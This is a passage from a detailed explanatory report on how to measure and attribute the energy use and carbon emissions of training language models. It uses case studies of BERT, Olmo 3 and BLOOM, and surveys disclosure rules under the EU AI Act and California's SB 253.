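A uses half as much energy as B to reach a target of 80 per cent, but only B reaches 88 per cent. If one method's curve were higher at every point, the choice of target wouldn't change which method was better. Multiplying the energy for both methods by the same carbon intensity gives curves of quality against emissions, and keeps changes in the grid from affecting the comparison.

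A curve also shows when further training is no longer worthwhile. In the federated experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, much longer runs gained little accuracy on most of the GPUs, so the last part of the curve would be nearly flat.

Thinking Machines Lab compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in this way, but plotted loss against steps instead of energy. If the two methods had identical curves but each LoRA step used 20 per cent more energy, for example, LoRA would need 20 per cent more energy to reach every level of loss.

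A curve of model quality against energy used can be misleading if the learning rate changes during training. Many runs lower the rate gradually towards zero over their planned length, and much of the improvement may come near the end. A model halfway through a 20-epoch run is therefore often worse than one from a run planned to last 10 epochs, so the long run's curve gives too high an estimate of the energy a shorter run would need to reach the same quality. Thinking Machines Lab avoided this problem by keeping the learning rate constant. When the rate falls, a fairer test is to train separate models for 5, 10 and 20 epochs and plot the final quality and total energy of each.

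## When tokens are a better unit than epochs

Epochs work well as a unit when every run uses the same dataset, but the amount of work in an epoch varies widely between datasets. In one BERT fine-tune described below, an epoch took about 20 seconds. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining run that lasted more than six weeks on up to 1,024 GPUs and ended before completing one epoch.

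Examples also differ in length. A question about a page of text takes far more computation than a one-line film review. Padding adds more computation. A GPU processes a batch as a rectangular block of numbers, so the program pads the shorter texts with blanks until they match the longest. If a batch holds texts of 10, 12, 15 and 40 tokens, the GPU processes 4 × 40 = 160 tokens, of which only 77 are text. Grouping texts of similar length would lower the energy per epoch without changing the data.

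Tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads, measure this work more directly. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into them before training. The number a run processes is:

tokens processed = examples × average length with padding × epochs

Models use different tokenizers, so the same text can give different token counts. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) warns that its totals for most of its data come from the publishers' counts and differ from the number of tokens the model consumed in training.

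### How far the compute approximation holds

Tokens predict energy because every token passes through the network. The approximation that compute-based tools use, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives the number of arithmetic operations, and it fits Olmo 3 fairly well. The 7-billion-parameter version trained on 5.93 trillion tokens and the 32-billion version on 5.5 trillion, so the larger one should have needed 4.2 times as many operations:

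(32 × 5.5) / (7 × 5.93) = 4.2

According to Morrison and colleagues, its pretraining used 1,423 megawatt-hours against 304 for the smaller one, or 4.7 times as much energy.

The approximation is less accurate for long texts because it leaves out the part of attention that compares each token with earlier ones, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. Ettinger and colleagues raised the text length from 8,192 tokens to 65,536 in a late stage of training, and the smaller model's speed fell from 7,700 tokens per second per GPU to 4,000. Energy per token rose by only about 36 per cent, because each GPU drew roughly 350 watts instead of 620. In three out of four layers of Olmo 3, attention covers at most 4,096 tokens, so a model without that limit would probably slow down more.

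For small models, the estimate depends on which parameters one counts. A language model uses a table of embeddings to turn each token into a list of numbers, and looking up an entry takes almost no arithmetic. Embeddings made up 53 per cent of the parameters in the smallest model that Chai and Xiong (2026) trained for *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* and 15 per cent in the largest. Including them more than doubles the estimate for the smallest model and adds 18 per cent to the estimate for the largest.

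Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their weights for each token, so the parameter count should include only those weights. With LoRA, the factor is about 4 instead of 6, because most weights stay frozen.

### BERT on eight datasets

The most thorough test of whether token counts predict energy use was done on BERT, an older and much smaller model. Wang, Na and colleagues (2023), in *Energy and Carbon Considerations of Fine-Tuning BERT*, fine-tuned it on eight datasets and two machines, one with RTX 8000 GPUs and one with A100s. Each run used one GPU and settings typical for the task. The tasks included judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE and MNLI), answering questions about a passage (SQuAD), classifying film reviews (IMDB and SST-2) and finding names (CoNLL).

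The researchers tracked energy with CodeCarbon and checked it against plug-in meters, reading both every 15 seconds. The meter readings were 1.05 times CodeCarbon's on the RTX machine and 1.09 times on the A100 machine. The researchers multiplied all their energy figures by 1.059, the average ratio over their test runs. This correction can't be assumed to hold for other machines, since Fischer's workstation tests imply much larger ones, from 1.25 to 1.43. Even on the A100 machine, the ratio ranged from 1.06 to 1.17 over six tests.

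The table covers the RTX machine. The per-epoch and per-token columns are calculations from the paper's figures.

| Dataset | Epochs | Average length with padding | Energy per epoch | Energy per 1,000 examples | Energy per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 3 | 128 | 2.7 Wh | 1.09 Wh | 8.5 Wh |
| MNLI | 3 | 90 | 313 Wh | 0.80 Wh | 8.9 Wh |
| SQuAD 1 | 2 | 336 | 269 Wh | 3.04 Wh | 9.0 Wh |
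| SQuAD 2 | 2 | 336 | 398 Wh | 3.02 Wh | 9.0 Wh |
| IMDB | 5 | 128 | 30 Wh | 1.21 Wh | 9.5 Wh |
| SST-2 | 3 | 40 | 27 Wh | 0.40 Wh | 10.0 Wh |
| CoNLL 2003 | 3 | 53 | 6.9 Wh | 0.49 Wh | 9.2 Wh |
| CoNLL 2012 | 3 | 65 | 69 Wh | 0.60 Wh | 9.2 Wh |

Across the eight tasks, energy per epoch varies almost 150-fold and energy per example 7.6-fold, but energy per token varies only about 1.2-fold. Steps are no better a unit than examples, because seven of the tasks used the same batch size. The token count has to include padding. Half the texts in SST-2 have 10 tokens or fewer, but padding brings the average to 40, so an estimate based on the median text length would be about four times too low.

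Running time was an equally good predictor, since the RTX machine drew close to 500 watts on every task. But a researcher can count the tokens before a run, while finding the running time takes at least a trial run.

Token count predicted energy use less well on the A100 machine, which used about 2.9 watt-hours per million tokens on SQuAD 1 and 6.3 on SST-2, probably because batches of short texts left much of the faster GPU unused. A per-token figure therefore applies only to similar hardware and texts of similar length.

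It also applies to only one model. Wang and colleagues repeated the fine-tunes with DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT with half the layers and 40 per cent fewer parameters, and used 47 to 49 per cent less energy. The saving is closer to the cut in layers than to the cut in parameters, which is a reason to leave embeddings out of the parameter count. Compressing the model took 188 kilowatt-hours. At the measured saving of 0.457 kilowatt-hours per run, recovering that energy would take about 410 fine-tunes on MNLI, not the 86 the paper gives.

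The researchers also pretrained BERT from scratch on all four GPUs of the RTX machine. This used 368 kilowatt-hours and emitted 175 kilograms, as much as 392 fine-tunes on MNLI or 45,109 on RTE. The counts differ so much because a run on MNLI processes over a hundred times as many tokens as one on RTE. Expressing pretraining emissions as a number of fine-tunes therefore means little unless one also names the dataset.

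### Fine-tuning current models

The 13 models that Sudhi and colleagues fine-tuned on medical questions are more typical of current practice. Each run used between 0.069 and 2.752 kilowatt-hours on one A40 GPU, but the number of epochs is unknown. The largest model used 0.55 kilowatt-hours per epoch if it completed the maximum of five, or 1.38 if it stopped after two.

Model size does not fully explain the differences in energy use. Qwen3 8B used 1.99 kilowatt-hours, while Llama 3.1 8B, a model of about the same size, used 1.07. Qwen may have trained for more epochs, or its tokenizer may have split the questions into more tokens. With token counts, a reader could tell whether Qwen processed more tokens or used more energy per token.

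Sudhi and colleagues duplicated the 450 training examples from one source, PubMedQA, to balance the dataset, so each epoch included them twice. They calculated the loss only on the answers, but the GPU still had to process the questions, so an energy estimate should count the tokens in both.

### Why pretraining often takes about one epoch

If a run lasts exactly one epoch, its average emissions per epoch equal its total. Pretraining has often lasted close to one epoch because developers had more text than they had the compute to process, and new text is usually at least as useful as text the model has already seen. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that the classical formulas for choosing a model's size and amount of data assume a single pass.

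Some training runs end before completing one epoch. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model that trained on 400 billion tokens from a collection of about 450 billion, or 0.89 epochs. Dividing its emissions by 0.89 would give a per-epoch figure 12 per cent higher than the run's actual total.

One epoch can also include the same text more than once. One epoch of Olmo 3 is a single pass over 5.93 trillion tokens, which Ettinger and colleagues selected from a pool of 9 trillion. They left out low-quality web pages and included the best ones up to seven times.

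Repeating whole datasets is likely to become more common, because computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. It was already accepted practice for code in 2024. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained on 3.3 to 4.3 trillion tokens from a dataset of just over 900 billion, with a limit of five epochs. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) reports a training stage of four epochs over 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text, so the average emissions per epoch are a quarter of that stage's total.

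Other developers choose a different number of epochs for each source. The German and English model repeats its best web text several times and skips the medium-quality text, so no single number of epochs describes the whole run. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that the best number of repetitions differs substantially between subjects, which supports treating sources separately.

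A repeated token takes as much energy as a new one, but the model learns less from it. Chai and Xiong measured how much less by training models with 23 to 361 million parameters on repeated and on fresh text. Tokens in a second epoch were worth 87 to 102 per cent as much as fresh ones. After eight epochs, in runs with 300 tokens per parameter, the repeated tokens were worth about 65 per cent as much as fresh ones on average, so the model learned as much as it would have from 1 + 7 × 0.65 = 5.6 epochs' worth of fresh text, using the energy of eight. In runs with only 5 tokens per parameter, the repeated tokens were worth nothing or did harm, so the seven extra epochs wasted energy.

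*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises a 2023 study which found that training for up to about four epochs caused almost no loss in quality and that useful gains continued to about 16. Chai and Xiong refine this rule of thumb. They find that the best number of epochs for a fixed dataset depends on the model, falling from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

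The order of the text also affects model quality. With the same number of tokens, repeating each part of the dataset several times before moving on to the next gave clearly worse models than repeating the whole dataset. A token count can therefore predict a run's energy use, but not the model's quality.

### Olmo 3 stage by stage

Training a reasoning model takes several stages, and the energy used per token differs greatly between them. After pretraining, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was trained on selected high-quality text (mid-training) and then on longer texts. It then learned to imitate worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning) and learned from pairs of better and worse answers (preference tuning), before a final stage of reinforcement learning.

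The table combines the energy figures from Morrison and colleagues with token counts from both papers. It covers only the final runs, not the experiments that preceded them.

| Stage | Tokens | GPU-hours | Datacentre energy | Energy per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5,500 billion | 1,050,287 | 1,422,705 kWh | 259 kWh |
| Mid-training (two runs) | 200 billion | 29,058 | 40,543 kWh | 203 kWh |
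| Longer texts | 100 billion | 23,497 | 26,559 kWh | 266 kWh |
| Supervised fine-tuning (two runs) | 88 billion | 18,070 | 24,864 kWh | 281 kWh |
| Preference tuning | not given | 661 | 499 kWh | – |
| Reinforcement learning, updating weights | 18.7 billion | 27,400 | 12,148 kWh | 650 kWh |
| Reinforcement learning, generating answers | not given | 68,500 | 85,817 kWh | – |

Pretraining used more energy per token than mid-training partly because it did not always run at full speed. Processing 5.5 trillion tokens would have taken about 780,000 GPU-hours at the 1,960 tokens per second per GPU that the team eventually reached. It actually took 35 per cent more, including time lost to crashes.

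The 88 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning are an estimate. Morrison and colleagues list 22.1 billion for each of the two runs, but Ettinger and colleagues trained for two epochs. If 22.1 billion were a run's total, each GPU would have processed only about 680 tokens per second, far fewer than the 1,180 it processed with much longer texts. The number is therefore probably for one epoch, so the table doubles it. Without the doubling, the energy per token would appear twice as high. Papers should state whether a token count covers one epoch or the whole run.

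### When the model generates its own training text

In reinforcement learning, the model answers each prompt several times and a program or another model scores the answers. Training then changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most of the energy goes into producing the answers. For Olmo 3 32B Think, the reasoning model, generation used 85,817 of the 98,464 kilowatt-hours of its specific post-training, or 87 per cent. (Post-training is everything after the base model, and the total here leaves out the supervised fine-tuning that the reasoning model shares with the instruction-following one.)

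The model's answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and it had to produce them one token at a time. Generating a batch took about eight times as long as training on it, so the GPUs that updated the weights were idle about 75 per cent of the time. These GPUs accounted for 28 per cent of the GPU-hours in this part of post-training but only 12 per cent of the energy.

An epoch in reinforcement learning is one pass over the prompts, but most of the tokens are in the model's answers. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 prompts and the model answers each one eight times. If the answers average 2,000 tokens, an epoch generates 16 million tokens. If the model later learns to reason at greater length and the average rises to 10,000, an epoch generates 80 million. Energy per epoch could rise about fivefold even though the dataset and hardware are the same. An estimate for the whole run based on its first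 epoch would then be far too low.

Steps are only slightly better than epochs as a unit. Ettinger and colleagues trained the first version of 32B Think for 750 steps in about five days, then continued to 2,300 steps for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. The 95,900 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning in the table equal almost 18 days on that many GPUs, so they probably include a large part of the extension. If so, dividing the energy by 750 would greatly overstate the energy used per step.

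Tokens are an imperfect unit for reinforcement learning, because the 18.7 billion in the table are only those the model trained on, and it generated more. When all the answers to a prompt get the same score, the model can't learn from comparing them, so the program discards them and generates others. Generating the discarded answers uses energy but adds nothing to the token count. Dividing all the energy for reinforcement learning by the tokens trained on gives about 960 kilowatt-hours per billion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and 6,300 for the instruction-following model. The two models have the same number of weights, so a difference that large must come from how the two runs worked.

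One possible reason is that GPUs spend time waiting. Answers vary in length, and a few very long ones can hold up a whole batch. *TIDE* (2026) finds that when the same GPUs alternate between generating and training, waiting for the slowest ones can waste up to 30 per cent of GPU-hours. Many teams use a separate group of GPUs for each task instead, but these groups can also be badly balanced. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a cluster with a small group for training and a larger one for generation, whose sizes stay fixed throughout a run. If answers get longer, the training group spends more time waiting.

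Reports are therefore more useful when they give the energy and number of tokens separately for generation and weight updates, including discarded answers. A developer deciding whether to continue a run needs the energy of recent steps, because early ones may have involved much shorter answers. Developers can then compare the total for the stage with what it achieved. In Olmo 3, reinforcement learning raised scores by 8 to 13 points on two tests of following instructions and by 5 to 6 points on two tests of reasoning.

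## What a project's total includes

The stage-by-stage figures for Olmo 3 cover only its final runs, which account for about 15 per cent of the emissions that Morrison and colleagues attribute to the whole project. The rest came from experiments, generating training text and making the hardware. Developers have no agreed standard for how much of this to count as training, so two of them could do identical work and publish very different totals.

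### Where to draw the boundary

The narrowest boundary includes only the run that produced the released model. Anyone following the published recipe would have to repeat this run, and only its emissions depend on how many epochs that model trained for. This boundary excludes the work of finding the recipe.

Restarts belong in the run total because producing the finished model required them. But a crash from a faulty cable arguably reveals nothing about the training method, and a second attempt on better machines might avoid it, so it helps to list restarts and repeated work separately when comparing methods.

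Idle energy is harder to assign to a project. Idle hours on a reserved cluster belong to the project that reserved it, but on a shared cluster each project's share depends on how much other people use the cluster. Suppose each server draws 7.79 kilowatts while training and 1.86 while idle, as at Brookhaven, and is idle for one hour for every hour it trains. Assigning the idle energy to the jobs adds 24 per cent to each job's energy. On a busier cluster, the same job would be assigned less idle energy.

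The argument for including experiments and failed runs is that a total without them would be the same whether the developer made one attempt or a hundred. But later models and other developers also benefit from the lessons, so attributing all the experiments' emissions to one model overstates what that model required.

Data generation raises a similar problem, because one dataset can train many models. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues, 2022) describes a project to build Arabic language models with up to 13 billion parameters. The project's software also sorted and filtered web text in dozens of other languages, which later projects could use. The project's total includes all of that processing, along with data storage, laptops and flights. About 35 per cent of the emissions came from outside pretraining.

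Manufacturing emissions occur before a run begins, so choosing where or when to run a job cannot change them. *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint* (Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends leaving them out of those decisions but including them in public reports. The distinction is sensible, since a report describes everything the model required.

Reporting each of these items separately would avoid most of the argument over what to include, because readers could add up the figures that suit their question. They can't do this with a single total, since they can't break it into its parts.

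### BLOOM's emissions, layer by layer

BLOOM, which researchers trained in France in 2022, was one of the first large language models with an account covering most of these items. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, started with the GPUs' electricity and then widened the boundary:

| Item in the final run | Emissions | Running total |
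|---|---|---|
| GPUs at rated power | 24.7 t | 24.7 t |
| Idle power, network, storage and cooling | 14.6 t | 39.3 t |
| Hardware manufacture | 11.2 t | 50.5 t |

To estimate the second item, they measured the cluster's power in three states. With the servers off, the network, storage and cooling drew 27 kilowatts. Turning the servers on but leaving them idle added 64 kilowatts, and training added another 109. Training accounted for only a little over half of the 200-kilowatt total.

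The two electricity figures probably overlap. The 24.7-tonne figure is based on each GPU drawing its full rated 400 watts, which already includes idle power, and the 14.6-tonne figure includes that idle power again. If the cluster drew 200 kilowatts throughout the 2,838 hours of training, it used about 568 megawatt-hours and emitted 32 tonnes, compared with the paper's 39.3.

Luccioni and colleagues also counted emissions from the project's experiments. Electricity for the GPUs alone produced 66.3 tonnes, 37 per cent of it from the final run. A trial model with 104 billion parameters accounted for 15.2 tonnes, and smaller models accounted for most of the rest. Evaluation, data processing and other tasks produced 5.8 tonnes. The model's own technical report, *BLOOM* (2022), gives the same 37 per cent and notes that the developers of OPT, a similar model from Meta, estimated their project's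 total at roughly twice the final run.

The paper's estimate for the whole project, 123.8 tonnes, is probably too low. It is the sum of 50.5 tonnes for the final run and 73.3 tonnes that appear to cover idle power and manufacture for the entire project, including the final run. If so, the estimate counts the final run's idle power and manufacture twice and leaves out the electricity the GPUs used in all the experiments. Adding the 73.3 tonnes to the project's 66.3 tonnes from GPU electricity instead gives about 140 tonnes.

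### Why manufacturing is not a start-up cost

A factory makes each GPU once, so manufacturing might look like a start-up cost. The usual method instead spreads it over the hours the hardware will be in use:

embodied emissions per GPU-hour = manufacturing emissions / hours of use over the GPU's life

In their 2025 paper on earlier Olmo models, Morrison and colleagues assumed that making an eight-GPU server emits 3,700 kilograms, or about 463 per GPU, and that it runs for four years:

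463 kg / (4 × 8,760 h) = 0.013 kg per GPU-hour

This method assigns longer runs a larger share of the manufacturing emissions. In the earlier example, start-up emitted 24 grams and each epoch emitted 16. If start-up occupies the GPU for 12 minutes and each epoch for 6, then at 13 grams per GPU-hour, manufacturing adds 2.6 grams to start-up and 1.3 grams to each epoch.

| Epochs | Electricity | Manufacturing | Total | Average per epoch |
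|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 g | 3.9 g | 43.9 g | 43.9 g |
| 10 | 184 g | 15.6 g | 199.6 g | 20.0 g |

The average per epoch now falls towards 17.3 grams instead of 16, because each hour of training adds a share of the GPU's manufacturing emissions. A restart adds to that share only for the extra time it takes. Manufacturing emissions would be a fixed start-up amount only if someone bought a GPU for a single run and then threw it away. All 463 kilograms would then count towards that run, however many epochs it lasted.

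The hourly rate divides up past manufacturing emissions, so training for another epoch doesn't add another 1.3 grams, although heavy use may lead someone to buy the next GPU sooner. The rate depends on assumptions about how long the hardware lasts and how busy it is. With a six-year life and 85 per cent use, the figures that the French computing centre gave Luccioni and colleagues, the rate falls to about 0.010 kilograms. Neither team had a manufacturer's figure for its GPUs, so the 3,700 kilograms combines the footprint of a comparable server with an outside estimate for the chips.

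Manufacturing accounts for 22 per cent of BLOOM's 50.5 tonnes but only 4 per cent of Olmo 3's total, even though the two papers assign similar manufacturing emissions to each GPU-hour. The shares differ because manufacturing makes up more of the total when electricity is cleaner. Electricity use emitted about 0.036 kilograms per GPU-hour in BLOOM's final run and 0.435 in Olmo 3's, mostly because France's grid was much cleaner than the one in Texas.

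### From 493 tonnes to 4,251

Morrison and colleagues have published project totals for two generations of models:

| | Earlier OLMo models (2025 paper) | Olmo 3 (2026 paper) |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs | 312 t | 647 t |
| Experiments and failed runs | 159 t | 2,757 t |
| Data generation | not listed | 675 t |
| Hardware manufacture | 22 t | 172 t |
| Total | 493 t | 4,251 t |

The earlier project included 813 development runs, which emitted about half as much as the final runs, or a third of the combined total. Development used 680,000 of the 1.65 million GPU-hours, or 41 per cent. Later papers blur the difference between development's ratio to the final runs and its share of the total. The Olmo 3 paper describes development in the earlier project as about 50 per cent of total compute. Bashir and colleagues give the final runs' share of project emissions as about 50 per cent, but it is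 63 per cent in the original figures.

Development's share of GPU-hours doubled to 82.2 per cent for Olmo 3, excluding data generation. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of training stages, each with its own settings to test. Experiments used 68.5 per cent of the GPU-hours in pretraining, where the final runs are very long. In every later stage, experiments used more than 91 per cent, reaching 97.5 per cent in mid-training, where the team tried many mixtures of data.

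Comparing the two totals exaggerates the growth in emissions, because only the 2026 paper applies the factor of 1.74 for equipment outside the GPUs. Applying it to the earlier models would raise their total from 493 to about 840 tonnes. Olmo 3's total would then be about five times theirs, instead of almost nine. The earlier total also counts one final run, which used 149 megawatt-hours, as zero because its electricity was hydroelectric.

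The 675 tonnes for data generation are less certain than the rest. The team generated text on Frontier, a supercomputer with AMD chips, using about 4.9 million processor-hours at an assumed 200 watts per processor. The published figure can be reproduced only by also applying the Texas cluster's overhead factors and carbon intensity, which may not suit Frontier.

Even the 647 tonnes for final runs cover several models. The largest run, pretraining the 32-billion-parameter version, emitted 472 tonnes, or 11 per cent of the project's 4,251 tonnes. Dividing the project total by that run's number of epochs would therefore give a meaningless figure.

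Large companies may divide computing between experiments and final runs in similar proportions. Morrison and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that final runs account for 10 to 23 per cent of research computing spending at three major AI companies. Spending is an imperfect guide to emissions, but the estimate provides independent support because it comes from company finances rather than GPU logs.

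No single multiplier converts a final run into a project total. In the Noor project, final training used 70 per cent of the electricity. For Moshi, a speech model from a new laboratory, Bashir and colleagues estimate that the final run produced 4 per cent of emissions. They suggest that projects with well-understood designs use two to three times the final run's GPU-hours, and that novel ones use up to 25 times as many. Olmo 3 has a conventional design but exceeded the lower range, using 5.6 times the GPU-hours of its final runs even without counting data generation.

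### The wrong cost per step

The best-known project estimate in this field, from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), was almost 19 times too high. The paper estimated the emissions from a neural architecture search, in which a program trains many candidate networks to find a good design, at 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes). That is about five times the lifetime emissions of an average American car, including its fuel.

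The search's developers had reported 979 million training steps in total. To convert steps into emissions, Strubell and colleagues took the time per step from the big Transformer, a translation model that completed 300,000 steps in 84 hours on eight GPUs. At that rate, 979 million steps would take 274,120 hours.

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* revised the estimate to 15.2 tonnes in 2021. The search had trained each small candidate on one chip, so multiplying by eight GPUs made the earlier estimate 8 times too high. Replacing the big Transformer's speed with that of the smaller base version, which took 12 hours for 100,000 steps, gives the remaining factor of 2.3.

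| | Original estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 979 million | 979 million |
| Hours per 300,000 steps | 84 | 36 |
| Running time | 274,120 h | 117,480 h |
| GPUs | 8 | 1 |
| Power | 1.515 kW | 0.189 kW |
| Energy, with a PUE of 1.58 | 656,347 kWh | 35,161 kWh |
| Emissions | 284 t | 15.2 t |

The number of steps was right throughout. The same mistake is easy to make with epochs, for instance by multiplying the emissions from one epoch of a large model by the number of epochs in a series of small trials.

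Emissions from a search like this are also a poor guide to those from ordinary training. Developers need to run the search only once, and anyone can then use the resulting design. Lakim and colleagues noted in 2022 that such searches had become fairly rare for very large models.

The correction doesn't undermine the paper's other evidence on development, which is more solid because it comes from the logs of a real project. Over 172 days, Strubell's team ran 4,789 jobs, using 239,942 GPU-hours in total, to build a program that analyses the grammar of sentences. Training the program once took about 120 hours and emitted 39 pounds, while the whole project emitted 78,468 pounds (36 tonnes), or 2,000 times as much. That multiple is far larger than Olmo 3's, partly because the final run was so small.

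### Many fine-tuned versions of one model

The projects described so far each did their own pretraining, but most people start from a model that someone else has pretrained. They could count all, some or none of the pretraining emissions in their total. Counting all of them risks double counting. For example, Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning and instruction-following variants share a base model whose training emitted 503 tonnes. Further training emitted 33 tonnes for the reasoning variant and 2 for the instruction-following variant. If each variant's total included the base model's emissions, the two totals would add up to about 1,040 tonnes, although the training runs emitted only 537.

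The problem grows with the number of fine-tuned versions. If pretraining emits 1,000 tonnes and 100 organisations each emit 0.1 tonnes fine-tuning the model, the true total is 1,010 tonnes.

| Who reports pretraining | Each fine-tuner reports | Sum of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| The original developer and every fine-tuner, in full | 1,000.1 t | 101,010 t |
| Only the original developer | 0.1 t | 1,010 t |
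| Fine-tuners, in equal shares | 10.1 t | 1,010 t |
| Nobody | 0.1 t | 10 t |

Equal shares add up to the right total, but each organisation's figure falls as more organisations fine-tune the model, even if nobody changes how they train. If only ten had fine-tuned it, each would have reported 100.1 tonnes. For an open model, the number of fine-tuned versions is also unknown.

Bashir and colleagues discuss three possible rules for reporting pretraining emissions. The original developer could report them all, publish an amount for users to claim with each download or request, or let each user declare a fraction and explain it. To set an amount per download, the developer has to forecast the number of downloads. If it divides 1,000 tonnes among an expected million downloads and there are two million, users will claim 2,000 tonnes. The fractions users declare may not add up to one either.

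The usual ways of dividing emissions between products, by use or by revenue, are not much help because nobody has usage data for open models and companies keep their revenue figures private.

Counting pretraining emissions only in the original developer's total is the simplest rule and the least likely to cause double counting. It also suits a fine-tuner's decision, because another fine-tune won't change emissions that have already occurred. However, it can make fine-tuning a huge model look almost emission-free. To address this, a fine-tuner can name the base model and list its published emissions separately from the total.

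Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives*, propose recording each model's ancestry along with its energy, carbon and water use, so that model-sharing sites could add up the emissions of a whole family of models. They argue that the fine-tuned versions of a model can together emit more than its original pretraining, and that nobody would know this without such records.

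Their main example doesn't support the first part of that argument. They cite 146 documented derivatives of Llama 3, each using 1 to 500 GPU-hours, and conclude that together these used 0.5 to 3 times the 7.7 million GPU-hours of pretraining. Even if all 146 took 500 hours, the total would be 73,000 GPU-hours, less than 1 per cent of pretraining. Matching pretraining would take 15,400 fine-tunes of that length. A very popular family might reach that number, but *Hugging Carbon* found that fine-tuned models contribute only a minor share of emissions, which suggests otherwise. Recording ancestry is still worthwhile, because without it nobody can determine whether a family's derivatives together use as much compute as its pretraining.

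### Spreading training emissions over use

Some developers and customers want a carbon figure for each request to a model, including a share of its training. The simplest version divides training emissions T by the number of requests N the model answers in its lifetime. If answering one request emits c, then:

emissions per request = c + T/N

Average emissions per request have the same form as the average per epoch, e + F/n. Each additional request lowers the training emissions per request but raises the total by c, the emissions from serving it. A heavily used model can therefore have very low training emissions per request even if its training was wasteful.

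Bashir and colleagues calculated training's share of emissions per request for a large model whose training used about 45,000 megawatt-hours. They compared a narrow boundary, covering mainly the final run, with a wide one that included experiments:

| Requests per day | 10 million | 100 million | 2.5 billion | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training's share, narrow boundary | 94% | 63% | 6% | 2% |
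| Training's share, wide boundary | 99% | 89% | 25% | 8% |

The number of requests matters even more than the boundary, and nobody knows it when training ends. In the researchers' list, leading models stayed in service for roughly 13 to 25 months before being retired or replaced. The researchers suggest starting with a cautious forecast, updating it as usage data arrives, and correcting the published figures when the model retires. For an open model that people run on their own computers, even the final number would be a guess.

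Morrison and colleagues estimated that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 would emit as much in use as in its final training run after about 1 billion typical chat requests if they arrived one per second on average, or 21 billion if the GPU could process them in large batches. Emissions per request therefore depend on how the operator runs the model, as well as on how the developer trained it.

For comparing training runs, the undivided total is better. It doesn't depend on the model's later popularity, and it doesn't change after publication.

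### What developers disclose

Most developers publish no carbon figure for training, and those that do usually cover only the final run. Meta has reported energy use and emissions for its Llama models, but its method has changed. It used the average US carbon intensity for the first generation, did not state the intensity for the second, and used regional figures for the third. Google published only a combined figure of 131 tonnes for pretraining two Gemma models and did not report the energy used.

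For most proprietary models, outsiders have to estimate emissions. Raza and colleagues give a range of 4,240 to 18,870 tonnes for GPT-4. GPT-3 is better documented because OpenAI supplied the datacentre's PUE and the GPUs' measured power, 330 watts each, for *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*.

Knowing where a model was trained can matter more than any other detail when estimating its emissions. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimates missing details for many models and compares some results with published figures. Its estimate for BLOOM was 220 tonnes, compared with a published range of 50 to 80, because it assumed the wrong location and electricity mix. Most of its other estimates were much closer to the published figures.

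Google and Microsoft publish sustainability reports with emissions totals for the whole company. Such reports have no separate line for AI, according to Eric Masanet, who studies datacentre energy at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and spoke to Marketplace for *California attempts to track AI's carbon emissions* (2026). Until November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had not published a carbon report.

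### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a figure for each model. Raza and colleagues explain that providers of general-purpose models must document known or estimated energy consumption. The documentation is for regulators, and providers don't have to publish it. Anyone converting the energy figure to emissions would also need to know where and when the training took place.

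California's SB 253 requires public emissions figures for companies, not for individual models. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that the law applies to companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Their first reports were due on 10 November 2026 and had to cover Scope 1, which is emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as gas turbines, and Scope 2, which is emissions from the energy it buys. From 2027 the law would also require Scope 3, which covers suppliers, customers and other indirect sources.

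The day before the deadline, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit let the Scope 1 and 2 requirements stand but found that the Scope 3 requirement probably violates the right to free speech. According to the law firm WilmerHale's analysis, *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the court reasoned that Scope 1 and 2 reports give investors facts about a company's own operations, while Scope 3 reports concern the conduct of too many other parties and are too weakly linked to investment decisions.

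In this preliminary ruling, the court decided only which claims are likely to succeed, so the Scope 3 requirement could still be upheld. A lower court has to decide whether Scope 1 and 2 reporting can remain in force without Scope 3, so the rest of SB 253 could also be blocked. WilmerHale expected further appeals.

Without Scope 3, disclosures under the law could show much less about training. A developer that rents cloud servers would normally count the emissions from their electricity in Scope 3, while the cloud company counts them in Scope 1 or 2. Emissions from making GPUs are also in the buyer's Scope 3. A developer that rents most of its computing could therefore report low Scope 1 and 2 emissions even in a year when it trained a very large model. Market-based accounting can lower the Scope 2 figure further.

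Neither law yields a public carbon figure for a training run. A company's annual total combines training with everything else it does, such as answering users' requests and running offices, and a long run may be split between two annual totals.

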